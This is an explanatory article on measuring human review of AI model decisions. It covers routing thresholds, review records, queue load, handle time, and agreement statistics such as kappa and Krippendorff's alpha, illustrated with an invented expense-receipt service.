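# Measuring human review of AI decisions: volume, handle time, agreement, error categories and drift by language, device and geography

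## What is a human review loop, and what should it record?

A human review loop is a process in which people check some of a model's decisions and an organisation uses their verdicts to correct, measure or retrain the system. Social media platforms run these loops on posts, finance departments on scanned invoices, and software teams on the changes that coding agents propose. The reviewers fix individual decisions, and their verdicts also provide data on the model, the written guidelines and the reviewers themselves. The usefulness of those data depends on what the organisation records during the review, because most details that go unrecorded can't be reconstructed later.

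In this invented example, a service checks 10,000 expense receipts a day, 8,000 in English and 2,000 in Spanish. A model reads each photographed receipt, decides whether the claim meets the employer's expense policy, and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. The service sends every decision that scores below 0.90 to a person. At first, that is 15% of receipts in each language, so reviewers see 1,200 English and 300 Spanish receipts a day and never see the other 8,500. The same measurements apply when people review a model's decisions about posts in content moderation or about other documents, such as invoices, and when they approve commands that an AI agent is about to run.

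### From the model's decision to retraining

For example, the model might decide, with a confidence of 0.83, that a claim for a restaurant bill written in Spanish breaks the policy. If its confidence scores are well calibrated, about 83 of every 100 decisions with that score are correct. The bill joins the review queue because 0.83 is below the 0.90 threshold.

Where the threshold should sit depends on costs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for it. Let q be the probability that the decision is correct, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the decision at once costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

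q < 1 − r − c/L.

If an error costs $40, a review costs $2 and reviewers leave 5% of decisions wrong, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90. If an error on a claim would cost $400, the threshold rises to 0.945. A single threshold for every receipt is therefore a simplification, and the calculation fails if the confidence scores are badly calibrated.

Lonkar would also send a document to review, whatever its confidence score, when its totals do not add up or its currency is unknown. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) is a specification for recording joint work by people and AI agents. It includes an example policy with full review for confidence below 0.70, spot checks from 0.70 to 0.85, and sampling or no review above that. High-stakes tasks always get full review. The cut-offs are illustrative and not based on measurements.

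Some teams also review items that no rule has flagged. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed data elements extracted from clinical-trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 elements with the lowest confidence and all 24 elements drawn at random from the rest. This is consistent with low confidence marking the harder cases, but the samples are small and the difference could well be chance. By a standard formula that Lonkar gives, zero errors in 24 independent checks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 12%.

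The reviewer who opens the restaurant bill can confirm the model's decision, correct it or escalate it. Another reviewer settles disputes, and teams differ on what this person should see. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a loop at Meta in which a language model and a human reviewer independently grade the same conversation between a customer and a business chatbot. If they agree, their label is final. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the model's reasoning, then decides. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), an evaluation of a content-writing system, a third reviewer judged 201 disputed candidates without seeing any earlier score. Meta's approach gives the final reviewer more information, while the Aegix approach keeps earlier scores from influencing the decision. Under both, only disagreements reach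 the final reviewer, so a mistake shared by the first two judges can be found only by auditing items on which they agreed.

The employee whose claim fails may then appeal. Appeals matter most where no reviewer saw the original decision, which is common in moderation. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions on eight very large platforms, found that platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish figures on user appeals, automation and timeliness, as *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) explains. Appeals are a biased sample because an employee will contest the rejection of a valid claim but has no reason to contest the payment of an invalid one.

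Finally, the verdicts return to the system. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 customer-support agents judged the model's suggested replies during their normal work, across more than 5,000 cases. Retraining cycles fell from three months to weeks. An automated filter removed 14.3% of examples before training the models that find and rank help documents, and 34.5% before training the model that writes replies. The search stage found 70.8% of the relevant documents with the filter and 67.0% without it, although helpfulness hardly changed. Raw verdicts therefore seem usable but noisy as training data. Luo and Gao add that a disputed verdict may call for a clearer guideline or a better-trained reviewer rather than a change to the model.

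There is no settled method for these stages. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, lists as open questions when to call in a person, whom to call, how to resolve disagreements and how to use the feedback.

### When reviewers act and what they see

Review before an action holds the item until a person has decided. The receipt service, for example, pays no claim that is waiting in the queue. Review after an action lets the payment go out and checks it later, which avoids delay and suits reversible mistakes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that if a coding agent's change becomes irreversible at deployment, a checkpoint after deployment can only document the result. Holding an action also requires the team to specify what pauses, who can release it and what happens to an approval that arrives after circumstances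 have changed.

Teams also choose whether reviewers see the model's answer before deciding. In blind review they decide first, while the receipt service's ordinary queue shows the model's decision on the screen. Showing it seems less wasteful than making someone redo the work, but reviewers may adopt the answer in front of them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this effect, in which 410 paid annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, these majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's labels by 40%. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions did not save time. On the main dataset, annotators averaged 54 seconds per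 excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

The task was subjective and the annotators were not experts, so the effect may be smaller for someone reading a printed total. Some suggestions may also have pointed people to themes they had missed. Either way, labels given after seeing the model's answer are not an independent test of the model. A compromise is to show the answer in the main queue and run blind review on a sample. *GAZE* (2025), a pipeline for labelling video, does this with a fixed share of the items that reviewers have accepted.

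### Precision, recall and prevalence

To measure errors, a team needs a reference label, which it treats as correct and usually gets from an independent expert. It also needs to choose which outcome counts as "positive", which here is a receipt that breaks the policy. Suppose experts check 1,000 receipts drawn at random from all traffic and compare their labels with the model's decisions.

| | Breaks the policy | Meets the policy | Total |
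|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model flags it | 40 true positives | 20 false positives | 60 |
| Model passes it | 10 false negatives | 930 true negatives | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged receipts that break the policy (40 of 60, or 67%). Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of policy-breaking receipts that the model flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of valid receipts that the model flags (20 of 950, or 2.1%). Prevalence is the share of all receipts that break the policy, here 5%. The model is right on 97% of receipts, which is only slightly better than the 95% a model would get by passing every receipt.

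Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If only 10 receipts in 1,000 broke the policy and the model's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, it would flag 8 of them along with about 21 valid ones. Precision would fall from 67% to 28% with no change in the model. The share of items that a model flags is not the prevalence either. Luo and Gao give the relation as

flagged share = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × prevalence,

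which for the table is 0.021 + (0.80 − 0.021) × 0.05 = 0.06. A dashboard would therefore show 6% of receipts breaking the policy when the true figure is 5%.

Faults in the reference labels affect all of these numbers. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had.

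### The four outcomes of a review

Lonkar separates four outcomes that a review team should count. The reviewer may catch a model error, for instance by approving a valid claim that the model rejected. The reviewer may accept a model error and let the rejection stand. The reviewer may wrongly change a correct output. The case may also stay unresolved and go to someone else, for instance because a crease hides the date. In addition to these four outcomes, the reviewer may confirm a correct decision. The list omits cases where the reviewer replaces one wrong value with another, such as changing a misread total of 485.00 to 45.80 when the receipt says 48.50.

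A log of reviewers' actions alone does not show whether reviewers were right. If they changed 100 decisions, they may have corrected 100 errors, or corrected 80 errors and made 20 correct decisions wrong. The decisions they confirmed likewise include both correct decisions and errors they accepted. The correction rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, is therefore not the model's error rate, and reference labels are needed to distinguish the two.

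Reviewers make mistakes in both directions. Luo and Gao compared human labels with audited labels of whether one of Meta's chatbots had completed the customer's task. Reviewers working alone had a recall of 73.1% and a precision of 51.3%, so nearly half of the conversations they marked as completed were not. The grading model alone had a recall of 53.8% and a precision of 66.7%. The combined workflow did better than either, with a recall of 76.9% and a precision of 71.4%, but the comparison has no confidence intervals.

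### What each review event should contain

An event record is the set of fields that the system stores each time someone reviews an item. For the receipt service it would look like this:

| Field | What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and output | The decision, with the versions of the model, prompt and image processing | Comparing errors before and after a release |
| Guideline version | The policy text and label list in force | Separating rule changes from changes in behaviour |
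| Interface version | The screen layout, and whether the model's answer was visible | Separating blind labels from assisted ones |
| Confidence | The score at the time of the decision, and the threshold | Checking calibration |
| Routing reason | Low confidence, failed check, random audit or appeal | Keeping different samples apart |
| Reviewer | A stable identifier for each person who gave a label | Comparing reviewers and finding training needs |
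| Timestamps | When the item entered the queue, when the reviewer opened it and when they decided | Separating waiting from working time |
| First and final label | Every verdict in order, without overwriting | Measuring agreement and reviewers' errors |
| Reason code | Why the reviewer changed or escalated the decision | Sorting errors by cause |
| Language, device, country | Attributes of the receipt and its upload | Finding groups with unusual error rates |

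Each review record should include the guideline version, because a change in the guidelines can look like a change in the content or the model. The EU's public database of moderation decisions changed its label list on 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *API and Schema*. The new list has a category for cyber violence and no longer has one for pornography or sexualised content. Someone who counted categories across that date without knowing about the change might conclude that one problem had appeared and another had vanished. In the receipt service, a stricter rule on alcohol could raise the correction rate, and without the guideline version a team might spend weeks looking for a fault in the model.

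If the routing reason is missing, items the system chose for their difficulty can't be separated from items it chose at random. In the clinical-trial project, the experts overturned 5 of the 40 low-confidence elements and none of the 24 random ones. The pooled rate is 5 of 64, or 8%, which describes neither group. The receipt service could halve its correction rate by adding enough easy random items to the queue, and without the routing reason nobody could tell this from a real improvement.

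Without the first reviewer's label, the record doesn't show mistakes that a second reviewer corrected. Suppose the model correctly rejects a claim, the first reviewer approves it, and a second reviewer restores the rejection. A record with only the model's output and the final label looks like a routine confirmation. The team cannot learn that a reviewer wrongly changed a correct output, or that the second review was worth doing.

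For written work, such as a support reply, two labels may not be enough. Shahid and colleagues propose storing the draft, the exact edits, the reviewer's rationale and whether the edit kept or replaced the original decision. An AI support agent that reaches the right decision in the wrong tone needs a different fix from one that offers the wrong refund. Shahid and colleagues also warn against automatically treating these edits as ground truth, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

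The case for these fields rests mostly on design reasoning. Lonkar, Jarmak, *GAZE* and the CHAP specification list similar fields, but none compares teams that keep full records with teams that do not. Existing public records are also less detailed than these lists. The Commission's schema requires the territory of a restriction and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated, but it makes language optional and has no field for model version or confidence.

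Legal duties are more general still. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic event logs from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the period of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording the points where someone exercised oversight, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, and who owned the final decision.

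More detailed records also reduce privacy, since they link named employees to places, purchases and devices, and reviewers to their mistakes. Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive content in a separate encrypted store and putting only a reference to it in the permanent log.

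## What do routed volume and handle time reveal?

Routed volume is the number of items sent to human review in a period, and handle time is the time a reviewer actively spends on one item. Volume multiplied by average handle time gives the hours of work a queue creates. Neither measure needs a reference label, so a team can track both from the first day. But each can change for several reasons, and the numbers alone don't show which.

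### Why routed volume changes

Routed volume is a product of two factors:

routed volume = traffic × routing rate.

The receipt service initially sends 10,000 × 0.15 = 1,500 items a day to reviewers. If the share of Spanish receipts scoring below 0.90 rises from 15% to 45% while the English share stays the same, reviewers get 900 Spanish receipts a day instead of 300, and the queue grows from 1,500 to 2,100. Traffic has not changed, so the routing rate accounts for the whole increase.

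If Spanish traffic had also grown, from 2,000 to 2,400 receipts, reviewers would get 1,080 of them, 780 more than before. The extra traffic at the old rate accounts for 60 of the additional receipts, and the higher rate on the old traffic accounts for 600. The other 120 arise only because both traffic and the rate rose, so a team should report them separately rather than attribute them to either factor.

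The volume of work sent to reviewers rises with demand. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. The number of lines in each change submitted by a person also roughly doubled, so a count of changes understates how much more code there was to read. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

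Routed volume also depends on how work is counted, so it can rise without any more content to judge. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator of Facebook's review queues that counts work in "jobs". Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs, and a report about a page can create a job for each of several posts.

The routing rate depends on the threshold, the model and the inputs. A threshold change is the easiest to recognise because somebody decided on it. Meta's automated code reviewer, RADAR, scores the risk of each change and can approve the safest ones without a person. When Meta widened the eligible group from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, but this is weak evidence for the looser threshold because RADAR selects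 low-risk changes.

If a team sets the routing threshold as a percentile and keeps recalculating it on current traffic, the routing rate stays constant even when every input gets worse, so the team can't detect the decline from routed volume.

A new model can change the routing rate even if the threshold stays the same. In an example published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers rescored old GPT-3 outputs with a later version of Perspective API, a service that scores the toxicity of text. A summary toxicity score fell from 0.75 to 0.62 although the texts were identical. A moderation queue with a fixed threshold would probably have shrunk. Wikimedia faced the same problem with ORES, its service for scoring Wikipedia edits and articles. In *New models coming to ORES* (2016), it warned that some new models might give noticeably different probabilities and published test statistics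 to help tool builders choose new thresholds.

Worse inputs, such as blurred photographs, can also lower confidence even if the model and threshold stay the same. To separate the two explanations, the receipt service can keep a sample of last month's Spanish receipts and score it with both the old and new models. If the new model gives the same receipts lower scores, the model explains at least part of the rise. If the scores match, the receipts have probably changed. Neither result shows that the model makes more mistakes, because it may only have become less confident.

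### Utilisation, backlog and Little's law

Suppose each review takes 90 seconds on average and the team has 48 hours of reviewing time a day. The original 1,500 receipts need 37.5 hours, but the new total of 2,100 needs 52.5 hours. Reviewers can finish 1,920 a day, so the backlog grows by 180 a day and reaches 1,800 after ten working days.

Utilisation is the time reviewers spend handling items divided by the time they are available. Here it goes from 78% to 109%. Above 100%, the backlog grows without limit, but waits become long well before that point because items arrive in bursts and some take much longer than others. Reviewers can't use a quiet hour's idle time later, and a team near full load has little spare time to clear a burst.

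A standard approximation for a single reviewer shows how sharply this happens:

average wait ≈ h × u/(1 − u) × (a² + s²)/2.

Here h is the average handle time and u is utilisation. a and s measure how irregular the arrivals and the handle times are, each as a standard deviation divided by its mean. If both equal 1 and h is 90 seconds, the average wait is about 5 minutes at 78% utilisation, 29 minutes at 95% and two and a half hours at 99%. Waits would be shorter if several reviewers shared a queue, but they would still rise more steeply near full utilisation.

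In a larger example, Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue to a review centre in Texas with 1,660 reviewer-hours available. The work there rose by only 52 hours, from 1,601 to 1,653, which raised utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. But the average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

Little's law connects the length of a queue to the wait. It states that

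L = λW,

where L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the average arrival rate and W is the average time an item spends there. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains why it holds: an item that someone can count in the queue is, at that same moment, adding to its own waiting time. If 1,500 receipts arrive over an eight-hour day and an average of 125 are open at any moment, each spends 125/187.5 of an hour in the system, or 40 minutes. The team doesn't have to time a single receipt to learn this.

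The law holds whatever order items are reviewed in, and for each class of item separately, so the service can apply it to Spanish receipts alone. It also holds over a finite period that ends with a backlog, but W then includes only the waiting done within that period. Over the ten overloaded days, the queue starts empty and averages 900 receipts, with 2,100 arriving each day, so W is 900/2,100, or 0.43 working days. The true average will be 0.47, because the 1,800 receipts still in the queue have not finished waiting. Little stresses that the law measures what has happened and does not forecast.

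Averages can also hide a minority of slow reviews. When Meta (2022) examined how long code changes waited for reviewers, the median was a few hours, but the 75th percentile was as much as a day longer. Engineers tended to be less satisfied with the process when the slowest quarter of their reviews took longer, so Meta made the 75th percentile its main target.

The receipt service could respond to its overload in several ways, each with a different effect on the measurements. Raising capacity to 52.5 hours would at best stop the backlog from growing on average. Restoring the old 78% utilisation would require about 67 hours of capacity. The service could instead lower the Spanish threshold until only 15% of receipts went to review. Routed volume would look normal again, but 600 receipts a day that were previously too uncertain to skip review would go through unchecked.

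A more flexible approach is to consider how many posts are already waiting when deciding what to send to review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) argues that fixed thresholds ignore changes in arrivals and staffing. Its algorithm sends a post to review if the expected loss from leaving it to the model exceeds an estimate of the delay it would cause, based on how many similar posts are waiting. In simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion, although the paper assumes that reviewers always discover the truth. This approach also makes routed volume harder to interpret, since a fall may mean only that reviewers were busy.

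### Defining handle time

Makhijani and colleagues define handle time as the time from when an item appears on the reviewer's screen to the decision, excluding inactive periods. They distinguish it from turnaround time, which runs from the item's arrival in the queue to its final decision. A receipt that waits six hours and takes 90 seconds to check has a long turnaround time but an ordinary handle time. Hiring reviewers shortens the wait, but speeding up the check itself requires a change such as a better screen layout.

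Deciding what counts as inactive is difficult. Software usually infers it from gaps in mouse and keyboard activity, and research on hospital record systems shows that the rules vary widely. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) found 58 articles that measured active use, only 34 of which explained how they defined it. One vendor, Epic, uses a five-second threshold for inactivity. Another, Cerner, counts a minute as active if it contains more than 15 keystrokes, 3 clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. According to a 2022 correction to the article, Cerner also counts periods in which logged events are less than 45 seconds apart. A 2026 study of emergency physicians, *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, used a one-minute cut-off, and *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient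 medicine residents* (2019) used five minutes.

These choices can change the measured handle time severalfold. Suppose a reviewer opens a receipt and the log then has gaps of 20 seconds, 40 seconds, 3 minutes and 30 seconds before the decision. With a one-minute cut-off, the handle time is 90 seconds. With a five-minute cut-off, it is 270 seconds. A five-second cut-off would count most of the review as idle, even if the reviewer was reading throughout. Short cut-offs can exclude careful reading, while long ones can include coffee breaks. Whatever the cut-off, the team can't tell whether the reviewer spent those 3 minutes phoning a restaurant or looking at another tab. The team should choose one rule, publish it and recompute old figures whenever it changes.

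Handle times usually have a long upper tail. If nine receipts take 60 seconds each and the tenth takes 600, the mean is 114 seconds, which isn't close to the time any receipt took. The median, 60 seconds, is the typical time, and the 90th or 95th percentile shows whether difficult receipts are taking longer to review. The mean is still the right figure for staffing, because total hours equal volume times the mean.

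### Reading a change in handle time

Suppose average handle time at the receipt service rises from 90 to 101 seconds. If English receipts take 80 seconds and Spanish ones 130, the larger share of Spanish receipts (a mix shift) is enough to produce this rise, even if no reviewer has slowed down. The team should compare times within each language before looking for other causes. If times within a language have risen too, there are at least four plausible explanations.

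| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Measurement that helps separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder items | New receipts take longer, while older ones take the same time as before | Return a fixed set of earlier receipts to the queue, unannounced, for reviewers who have not seen them |
| Worse interface | Experienced reviewers slow down on the day of a release, in every language | Assign reviewers at random to the old and new screens, and log loading times and clicks |
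| New reviewers | Recent starters are slow and speed up over several weeks | Compare reviewers by length of service on the same receipts |
| Translation work | Reviewers slow down only in languages they read poorly | Log the use of translation tools, and give the same receipts to fluent readers |

Volume and handle time are more informative together. If the number of Spanish receipts sent to reviewers triples and the time per receipt falls, the model's confidence may have dropped on easy receipts that don't need review. If the time per receipt rises instead, poorer photographs are a more likely explanation. The correction rate helps test both explanations, because reviewers should rarely need to change receipts that were sent to them needlessly.

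A fall in handle time is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may have become more skilled or may be checking less. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati report that the volume of code at Salesforce grew by about 30% and proposed changes regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest changes levelled off or fell, and they interpret this as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging properly with them. This is plausible, but they give no figures for review time, and the article presents the company's own review tool as the remedy. Plotting handle time against item size is still a useful check. If a receipt with forty lines takes no longer than one with four, the team has a reason to look at how people are reviewing it.

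### What reviewers do with less time

Strong evidence on time limits comes from a setting without AI. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) examines the US Patent Office, which expects examiners to work faster as they move up its pay grades. For each patent application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the time allowed falls from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 at grade 14. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not systematically receive better inventions.

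The study covered more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners, and it compared each examiner's work at different grades. The grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points between grades 7 and 14 as the allotted time roughly halved, with the size of the rise depending on how the analysis handled years of experience. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application, were less likely to approve the inventions that these examiners had approved.

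Promotions also raise pay, and at the highest grades they give examiners the right to sign off their own decisions. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also jumped at lower promotions, which carry no such right, and that pay rises within a grade did not have the same effect. After a promotion, grant rates eventually tended to drift down until the next cut in time. This makes the cut in time the most convincing explanation, although the study did not directly measure whether a given patent was valid.

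Under time pressure, examiners also erred towards granting applications, the decision that took less work. An examiner must explain a rejection, while a grant requires almost no justification. In many review tools, confirming the model's output is quicker than correcting it, because a correction requires a new value and a reason code. A rushed team would then correct less, and the lower correction rate could look like an improvement in the model.

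*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a review process adapts when volume outgrows it. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged (accepted) pull requests. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

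The company coped mainly by sending a smaller share of pull requests to people. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a written comment fell from 39% to 21% of pull requests. Approvals without comment stayed near 50%, so their share of human-reviewed pull requests rose from a little over half to about 70%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, accounting for almost all of the extra work.

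Waiting times alone would have been misleading. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, but for pull requests that received a commented review, it peaked near 114 hours and stayed around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed this slower review process. He and colleagues also had to start the review clock at the first human response, because bots that reply within seconds would have made the wait for a reviewer look negligible.

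The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts can miss defects that develop slowly. The data also come from a single company with unusually generous AI budgets, and the review trends are descriptive, so they do not prove that review load led reviewers to approve changes without comment. Reviewers who leave no comment may still have read the change carefully.

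### When handle time becomes a target

At 2,100 receipts a day, the team's 48 hours would cover the queue if each review took 82 seconds instead of 90. A manager might reasonably see an 80-second target as cheaper than hiring, but the target doesn't specify which part of the review to shorten, and the patent evidence suggests that people will cut the searching and explaining.

Reviewers can also meet a target without speeding up the process, by choosing short receipts, leaving difficult ones for colleagues or escalating early. If someone escalates a receipt after 30 seconds and a senior reviewer spends 120 seconds on it, the first reviewer's average improves, but the receipt takes 150 seconds in total. Handle time per resolved item should therefore include every person's time on every visit, particularly where items can return to the queue.

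Meta tried to prevent this problem when it set out to speed up code review. It aimed to reduce "Time In Review", the time a change spends waiting for reviewers to act. It also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change, reasoning that careless approval would reduce it. But a reviewer can have a change open without paying attention to it, and reviewers who know about the measure can leave the window open deliberately. Eyeball Time works better alongside tests of whether reviewers catch errors.

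Meta also reduced waiting by having a bot remind the most likely reviewers about overdue changes, without asking anyone to read faster. The reminders cut average Time In Review by 7% and the share of changes waiting more than three days by 12%.

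## How is agreement measured, and what does a score mean?

Agreement is how often two judges give the same label to the same item. A team that reviews receipts and reports "92% agreement" could mean any of three things. Two reviewers may have labelled 92% of receipts identically without seeing each other's answers, which shows how consistently people apply the guidelines. Reviewers may have left 92% of the model's decisions unchanged, which means a correction rate of 8%. Or reviewers may have matched an expert's reference label on 92% of receipts, which measures accuracy. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) calls agreement between reviewers "reliability" and agreement with a reference standard "validity".

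Agreement between reviewers is informative only if they work independently. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests that two reviewers who both see the model's answer will probably move towards it, and so agree more often, whether or not the answer is right. Even independent reviewers can share a mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that their labels are correct.

### Four scores from one table

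Suppose two reviewers independently check the same 1,000 receipts.

| | Second reviewer: valid | Second reviewer: invalid | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First reviewer: valid | 900 | 40 | 940 |
| First reviewer: invalid | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of receipts with matching labels, which here is (900 + 20)/1,000, or 92%. Some of those matches would occur even if neither reviewer looked at the receipts, because both label nearly all of them valid.

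Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would result if each reviewer kept the same label frequencies but assigned the labels at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Each reviewer calls 94% of receipts valid, so by chance both would say "valid" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of receipts and "invalid" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. p_e is therefore 0.8872, and kappa is 0.0328/0.1128, or 0.29. In 1,000 receipts, chance would produce about 887 matches, and the reviewers reached about 33 of the 113 further matches possible. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

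Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form but a different p_e. The underlying assumption is that reviewers are certain about some items and guess on the rest, so only matches that involve a guess are due to chance. With two labels, a guess matches half the time. Gwet estimates the frequency of guessing as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the reviewers call invalid. Half of that gives

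p_e = 2p(1 − p),

which is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128 here. AC1 is therefore 0.8072/0.8872, or 0.91.

Specific agreement is calculated for one label at a time. For "invalid", it is twice the number of receipts that both reviewers call invalid, divided by the total number of "invalid" labels they gave. Here that is 40/120, or 33%. The same calculation for "valid" gives 1,800/1,880, or 96%.

The same 1,000 receipts give scores of 92%, 0.29, 0.91 and 33%. A manager who saw only the AC1 score of 0.91 would probably leave the guidelines alone. But the 33% specific agreement on rejections means that when one reviewer rejects a claim, the other approves it two times in three.

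### Several reviewers, missing labels and ordered grades

Cohen's kappa needs two reviewers who have both labelled every item. Review teams rarely work like that, and Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all items. In this example, three reviewers grade receipts as 0 (no breach), 1 (minor breach) or 2 (serious breach), and a dash marks a missing grade.

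| Receipt | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | – | 1 | – |

Receipt 6 drops out because it has only one grade. Of the 12 remaining grades, only the two on receipt 3 conflict, so D_o is 2/12, or 0.167. Two grades drawn at random from the 12 would differ 71.2% of the time, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.167/0.712 = 0.77.

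This calculation counts every disagreement equally. If the grades are evenly spaced, the team can use squared differences instead, so that confusing 0 with 2 counts four times as much as confusing 1 with 2. Alpha then rises to 0.90, because the only conflict is between neighbouring grades. If reviewer C had graded receipt 3 as 0, the unordered alpha would have been 0.75, almost the same as before, but the ordered alpha would have fallen to 0.62. Six receipts are far too few for a real conclusion, but they show why any report of alpha should state which distance was used.

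With two reviewers and no missing labels, alpha is often close to kappa, and both are 0.29 for the 1,000 receipts. The scores diverge when one reviewer rejects much more than the other, because alpha pools the reviewers' label frequencies while kappa keeps them separate. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) is therefore not quite right to treat the two as mathematically equivalent for two reviewers with complete labels.

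When reviewers can give an item several labels, percent agreement can be high even if they chose none of the same labels. If two reviewers each tick one of 20 reason codes, but not the same one, they still match on the 18 boxes both left blank, which is 90% agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that adding irrelevant labels to a list raises this kind of agreement, and recommends inspecting each label separately.

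### Why rare labels lower kappa

If the same two reviewers had agreed on 460 valid and 460 invalid receipts and again disagreed on 80, 40 in each direction, percent agreement would still be 92%. But chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa would be 0.84 instead of 0.29. For a given percent agreement, kappa falls as one label becomes rarer, which is called the prevalence effect.

Kappa can fall when one label becomes rare, even if the reviewers' skill stays the same. Suppose two reviewers each label 95% of valid receipts and 95% of invalid receipts correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 90.5% of receipts, whatever share of them is invalid. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.81 if half of the receipts are invalid, 0.45 if 5% are and 0.14 if 1% are. A team that compared kappa between two slices with different shares of invalid receipts could easily conclude, wrongly, that the reviewers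 in one were careless.

But the lower score also reflects a real problem. Reviewers' rejections, like the model's flags, become less dependable as invalid receipts become rarer. When 1% of receipts are invalid and one of these reviewers rejects a receipt, the other rejects it only about 19% of the time.

Shankar and Bangdiwala also examine how kappa can rise when one reviewer is systematically stricter than the other. If all 80 splits in the original table came from one reviewer rejecting receipts that the other approved, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.31, because chance agreement falls when reviewers use the labels at different rates. Each reviewer's rejection rate should therefore appear next to kappa.

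### The dispute over which statistic to use

In an example Gwet uses to argue against kappa, two raters classify 125 people. Both say "yes" for 118, they disagree on seven, and they never both say "no". They agree on 94.4%, but kappa is slightly negative. Gwet considers this result paradoxical and expects such raters to have high reliability. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what the labels are for. If "no" marks the invalid claims that a service is trying to find, the raters did not agree on any of them.

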